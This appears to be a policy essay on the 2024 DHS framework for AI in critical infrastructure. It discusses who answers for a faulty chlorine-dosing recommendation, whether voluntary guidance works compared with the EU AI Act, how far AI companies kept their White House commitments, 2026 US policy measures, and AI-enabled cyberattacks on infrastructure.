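If an AI system recommends slightly too little chlorine, the water utility is most likely to notice first, from the chlorine level in the treated water. The cloud provider would probably see nothing wrong, because its machines are working and the recommendations arrive on time. Its duty to keep data available wouldn't help, since an available service can still give bad advice. The developer should watch for "unusual or adversarial activity", but a slightly low dose might look normal. The developer would be more likely to notice if several utilities reported the same problem, which is a good argument for sharing performance data.

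The utility has legal reporting duties that exist independently of the framework. Federal regulations (eCFR) require each owner or operator of a public water system to notify the public of drinking-water violations. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives water suppliers 24 hours to warn people when their health could be affected immediately. If the low dose broke a federal standard, the utility would have to tell its customers, whoever caused the error.

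How the utility would alert the other companies is less certain. DHS asked developers to handle reports of vulnerabilities and cloud companies to set up channels for reporting suspicious or harmful activity. A bad recommendation caused by a non-malicious update arguably fits neither category. It fits better under the operator's duty to share performance data, but that duty sounds like a routine exchange, and this warning should go out the same night. Other utilities may have installed the same update, and the developer's duty to communicate risks should cover warning them once it knows about the fault. Under the more direct 2025 guidance, an AI vendor should disclose any sign that its product can give improper advice.

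To correct the problem, the utility should stop using the model and go back to setting doses by hand, the backup it is expected to maintain. The developer should withdraw or repair the update. If people may have drunk unsafe water, public health agencies also have to respond. Civil society has no role in the emergency response, although researchers could later add cold-water conditions to a shared set of tests.

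### Who answers for it?

So far the example has assumed that everyone knows the update was to blame, but in practice that can take time to establish. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) recounts that this first looked like normal variation in performance but turned out to come from three separate infrastructure bugs. The water utility would see only a strange dose on a screen. It could have come from the model, the cloud provider's machines or one of the utility's own sensors, and each company would have a reason to suspect the others first.

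The broad definition of a developer adds to the uncertainty. Suppose the software company had built its dosing tool on a larger AI company's general model, and an update to that model caused the error. Both companies are AI developers under the framework, with the same list of duties. But the larger company may not know that anyone is using its model to treat water, and the smaller one may have no control over the update.

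Sheh and Geappen divide the AI supply chain more finely, into data, models, programs and infrastructure. They then separate the roles within each, such as the creator of a model, its host and the integrator who combines programs into a product. They aim to help people with little AI expertise work out whom to ask about a risk. They compare the AI supply chain to that of processed food, where batch numbers let a manufacturer trace a contaminated ingredient and recall the right products. A similar record for the dosing tool would show which utilities had received the faulty version. Methods for keeping such records for AI are still being developed.

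The developer seems most at fault in the example, because it sold a product for treating water without testing it properly in the cold. The utility would be less at fault, but still partly responsible, if it had set no minimum dose. The framework supports both judgements reasonably well. But it sets out what each group should do, not who pays for the damage, so the utility would have to rely on its contract and ordinary law for that. The utility also has to explain the problem to the people who drank the water.

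A better contract could close much of the gap. The 2025 guidance recommends that operators define everyone's role across the life of an AI system, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. It also suggests negotiating for details of a product's AI features and the ability to turn them off. The water utility could also ask for advance notice of updates and the right to return to an earlier version. A large utility might get these terms, but a small one may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

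NIST has started work that could help smaller operators ask more of their vendors. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced plans in April for an infrastructure version of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework. The new version is meant to help operators tell developers and others in the supply chain what they need from an AI system, in enough detail to act on. If many small utilities made the same requests, vendors would find them harder to refuse.

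## Can voluntary guidance protect critical infrastructure?

A company can ignore the framework without breaking the law or being fined. The published summaries describe no duty to tell DHS or the public which recommendations a company has followed, so it can ignore the framework without disclosing that. The guidance also depends on officials to promote it, and those officials change with each administration. President Trump's revocation of Biden's order ended the plan to make parts of DHS's earlier guidelines mandatory.

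Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) make a similar objection to voluntary AI commitments in general, calling them "a fragile foundation for governance", though they do not discuss the DHS framework. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, they argue that a company improves its reputation by announcing a watermark, a detectable signal hidden in AI-generated content, whether or not the watermark works well. A robust one costs money, and users may leave for a competitor that has none. They add that companies hesitate to invest in something the next government may not care about, and give the revocation of Executive Order 14110 as an example.

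How well the framework's voluntary guidance works depends on the duty. A water utility has its own reasons to keep a backup for its dosing software, since its customers will complain if the water stops. It has much less incentive to get outside assessments or share performance data, which mostly benefit others, so voluntary guidance is least likely to work for duties like these.

### The case for voluntary guidance

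Mayorkas was counting on the board's members to spread the framework in the United States. He also wanted companies to use it "across the Atlantic" and hoped it would help harmonise AI standards, Government Technology reported. He feared that premature regulation could "suffocate our inventiveness". He considered the duties realistic, telling reporters that the framework was "not a document that advances theories", according to Federal News Network.

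The law firm Morrison Foerster forecast that the recommendations "may become industry standard", through either government directives or companies' own efforts. It took industry's help with the drafting as a sign that companies wanted safety measures. That is some evidence, but companies risk little by helping to write guidance that carries no penalties. The forecast is also more convincing for AI developers and cloud companies, whose leaders sat on the board, than for hospitals and banks, which had no representatives on it.

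If the framework became an industry standard, it could gain some force without a new law. American courts can consider industry practice when they decide whether a company took reasonable care, and a utility could write the duties into its contracts. Government purchasing can also help, as Nemecek and colleagues show with cryptographic modules, the hardware and software that encrypt data. Accredited private laboratories test each module against a standard, NIST validates the results and keeps a public registry, and federal buyers rely on that validation. A vendor can refuse to take part, but it gives up government customers. DHS wrote a list of duties for AI, but the summaries mention no comparable test or registry.

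Despite their criticisms, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that voluntary measures also let companies try different ways of meeting a commitment and aim at something other than minimising their legal risk. Voluntary promises can outlast the government that asked for them. The commitments AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

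### Have AI companies kept similar promises?

It is hard to judge how many organisations follow the framework, because they don't have to report whether they do and many of the measures it recommends were ordinary security practice long before 2024. A cloud company that vets its suppliers, for example, may do so without having read DHS's advice.

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 offer indirect evidence about whether voluntary guidance works. According to Alston & Bird, DHS meant the framework to complement and advance them, along with other federal guidance. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the developer's controls.

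Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on each. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Eight of the 16 companies had an executive on the DHS board, and three of them (Adobe, IBM and Nvidia) scored zero on model weight security.

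These scores measure disclosure, so they are a poor guide to what the companies did in private. Few of the commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to explain how it guards its model weights. The study's evidence also stops at the end of 2024, and it cannot show what the companies would have done without the commitments. But the scores do show how little an outsider could confirm more than a year after most of the companies made public promises to the White House, and most of the organisations the framework addresses have made no such promises.

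Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, targeted at particular companies or layers of the supply chain, and open to public checking. The framework does well on targeting. The White House had asked every company to protect model weights, including some that mostly didn't develop models, whereas DHS gave cloud companies, developers and operators separate lists. The framework does less well on precision because it uses qualifiers such as "commercially reasonable".

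The biggest gap is the lack of public checking. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on what they have done. DHS could have asked the board's members for such a report to test Mayorkas's hopes. However, the board no longer existed six months after the framework's publication.

### The European Union's binding rules

The European Union made its requirements legally binding. Its AI Act classifies AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the management and operation of critical infrastructure. A system that shuts a valve when water pressure gets too high would probably fall into this category, but a chatbot that answers questions about water bills normally would not. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it needs adequate risk assessment and mitigation, traceable results and appropriate human oversight. The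 Act also provides for market surveillance and penalties.

The EU AI Act and the DHS framework address many of the same subjects, but Morrison Foerster points out that the Act leaves companies to turn general requirements into practical steps. DHS was more specific about who should do what. A utility could reasonably use the framework's list to prepare for duties like those in the Act.

It is too early to know whether the European approach prevents more failures. When Morrison Foerster compared the two documents, the Act was due to apply in full by August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as infrastructure. Even on the original timetable, these duties would have applied for only four months by December 2026.

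A binding rule can also be too vague to enforce. The Act requires watermarks and similar markings to be robust "as far as this is technically feasible", which resembles the qualifier DHS used for labelling AI-generated content. Nemecek and colleagues tested whether watermarks from four industry systems survived everyday changes such as paraphrasing, compression and added noise. In their small sample, the watermark was still detectable in only one of 20 altered text and audio samples, compared with 19 of 20 for images and video. They conclude that regulators need a common benchmark to set a threshold and meaningfully check compliance. A law that required "appropriate" human involvement in running a power station would have the same problem.

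### American policy since 2025

The Trump administration has continued to prefer voluntary measures, mostly about cybersecurity. The table matches the main ones, and one outside proposal, to the closest duties in the 2024 framework by subject only. A match does not mean that officials worked from the framework.

| Measure | Closest duties in the 2024 framework |
|---|---|
| AI threat-sharing centre (planned) | Reporting suspicious activity through existing industry channels |
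| Pre-release testing of advanced models (June 2026 order) | Developers' tests for dangerous capabilities; support for independent assessments |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws (June 2026 order) | Reporting and handling vulnerabilities |
| New partnership councils (July 2026) | Sharing information about risks and incidents |
| AI as a critical infrastructure sector (proposed August 2026) | None directly, though federal help could make developers' and cloud companies' systems more secure |

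The threat-sharing centre would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it could help federal agencies quickly alert infrastructure operators to new attacks and to vulnerabilities in AI models, but that it had no timeline. In February 2026, according to CyberScoop, a senior CISA official was still discussing plans to develop it.

#### Testing models and finding flaws

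Trump signed the most important of these measures, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* describes the testing. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA design a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

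The government can now do some of the testing of these models that the 2024 framework left to developers. An independent test is more credible than a company's own, if the company takes part. But the order covers only cybersecurity. A model with no unusual hacking ability could pass the test easily and still give bad advice about chlorine.

The public also can't see the results. White House officials discussed a voluntary review process with AI companies in August 2026 but did not publish it. Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, know the details, according to a news article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, an AI policy research group. Aya Ibrahim, a senior fellow there, objected that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks" the companies have to meet. She was criticizing this process, not the DHS framework. DHS did publish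 its recommendations, so a utility could check a vendor's product against them and ask questions.

The clearinghouse has a more direct connection to infrastructure. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which ones are real, and help distribute repairs. The White House announced in July that it would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together for this work, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). S&P Global calls the initiative Gold Eagle. It offers more help with vulnerabilities than the framework did, because it gives companies a central place to take a problem. But it deals with flaws that attackers could exploit, and an update that performs badly in winter may not contain one.

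Trump also ordered CISA to make cybersecurity tools easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, and told other officials to look for grants that could fund the use of AI to find vulnerabilities. For a small utility, this could matter more than another list of duties, because a waterworks without a security specialist will struggle to carry out those duties whether they are voluntary or compulsory.

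#### Rebuilding a forum for sharing

DHS has also replaced the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which it closed in March 2025, with the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). The official notice of 1 July, summarised in Rural Health Information Hub's *DHS* (2026), announced the new body's establishment, although Smart Cities Dive described it as a proposal. CISA manages it through councils for sectors, groups of sectors, industries and regions. CyberScoop reported that its key meetings are exempt from public transparency laws, as the AI board's were.

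The gap between the two bodies provides some of the best evidence on what makes voluntary cooperation work. The old council gave companies legal protections when they shared information with the government. After DHS closed it, industry representatives from several sectors said they had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with officials. ANCHOR-CI lacks the old liability protections. Errol Weiss, security chief at the health sector's ISAC, told Smart Cities Dive that the government needed to address the "legal exposures" that often prevent companies from sharing information about sensitive incidents.

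Operators may hesitate to share data on AI performance for the same reason. Congress could protect companies that report problems promptly without making any of the framework's duties compulsory. People debating penalties tend to overlook this use of law. Congress would have to write the protection narrowly, so that a developer could not escape a lawsuit over a faulty product just by reporting the fault.

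#### CISA's reduced role

Guidance without penalties relies on persuasion, and CISA, the agency best placed to persuade operators, has lost influence. The June order gives CISA several tasks, but Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that the agency had no visible role in the government's latest AI security project. It was still absent a month later. Experts warned in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

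CISA's capacity is another concern. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in the Obama White House, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that the agency lacked "the bench strength" to join the policy discussion. Its new strategic plan mentions AI only briefly, according to Geller's *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* (2026). In the plan, CISA does promise guidance on dependence on outside suppliers, a problem close to the one that led the board to divide up responsibilities.

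Some outsiders want CISA to have a larger role. In August 2026 the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency. The sector would include leading models, their weights, data centres and chips. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* explains that designation brings federal help, often free, such as threat intelligence and incident response. Designation would not by itself require developers to carry out the duties DHS recommended.

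The proposal to make AI a 17th critical infrastructure sector has a reasonable basis, since an attack on one widely used model or data centre could affect many sectors. Iranian drones have already struck Amazon data centres, a threat that the usual locks and guards don't address. But Matt Hayden, a former DHS official, predicted that departments would fight over who would lead. Bob Kolasky, who once ran CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects AI companies to receive the designation eventually. But he warned that the existing 16 sectors are "all over the place" in how they function, so adding another might not achieve much.

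### What is at stake

Attackers are already using AI against critical infrastructure while these arrangements remain unsettled. On 5 December 2026, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the term the Trump administration has ordered agencies to use for AI.) The attackers automate several stages of a break-in, from looking for weaknesses to stealing data. One of their tools is ARTEX. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that attackers had already used it against energy, health care and financial organisations, among others. CISA said that week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

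The warning does not show that binding AI rules would have prevented these attacks. Criminals won't follow a framework for responsible developers. Ordinary security matters more against such attacks, and lawmakers could require it without passing an AI law.

The FBI's notice is also voluntary guidance. In it, the FBI advises security teams to look for sudden bursts of traffic, accounts created within seconds, and the word "artex" in the label a program sends when it contacts a website. Attackers can change that label in minutes, so a regulation that took a year to write would be useless for spreading this kind of warning. A regulation could still require every large utility to have someone who reads such notices and acts on them.

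The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is more concerned with the AI that operators install themselves. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that adoption is moving faster than the ability to guard against the risks. They compare it to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems they still struggle with. The failure of an AI control system could now cut off power or water. They want safeguards in place before operators find it too difficult or expensive to change course.

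The comparison suggests that waiting to see whether voluntary guidance works could do harm, though it doesn't prove that compulsory rules in the 1990s would have kept attackers out or that they would prevent AI failures today. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually replace human labour, which would leave fewer people able to step in when something goes wrong. Before installing an AI system, a utility can fairly cheaply require manual controls and regular practice in using them. This will be much harder once the people who knew how to run the plant by hand have left.
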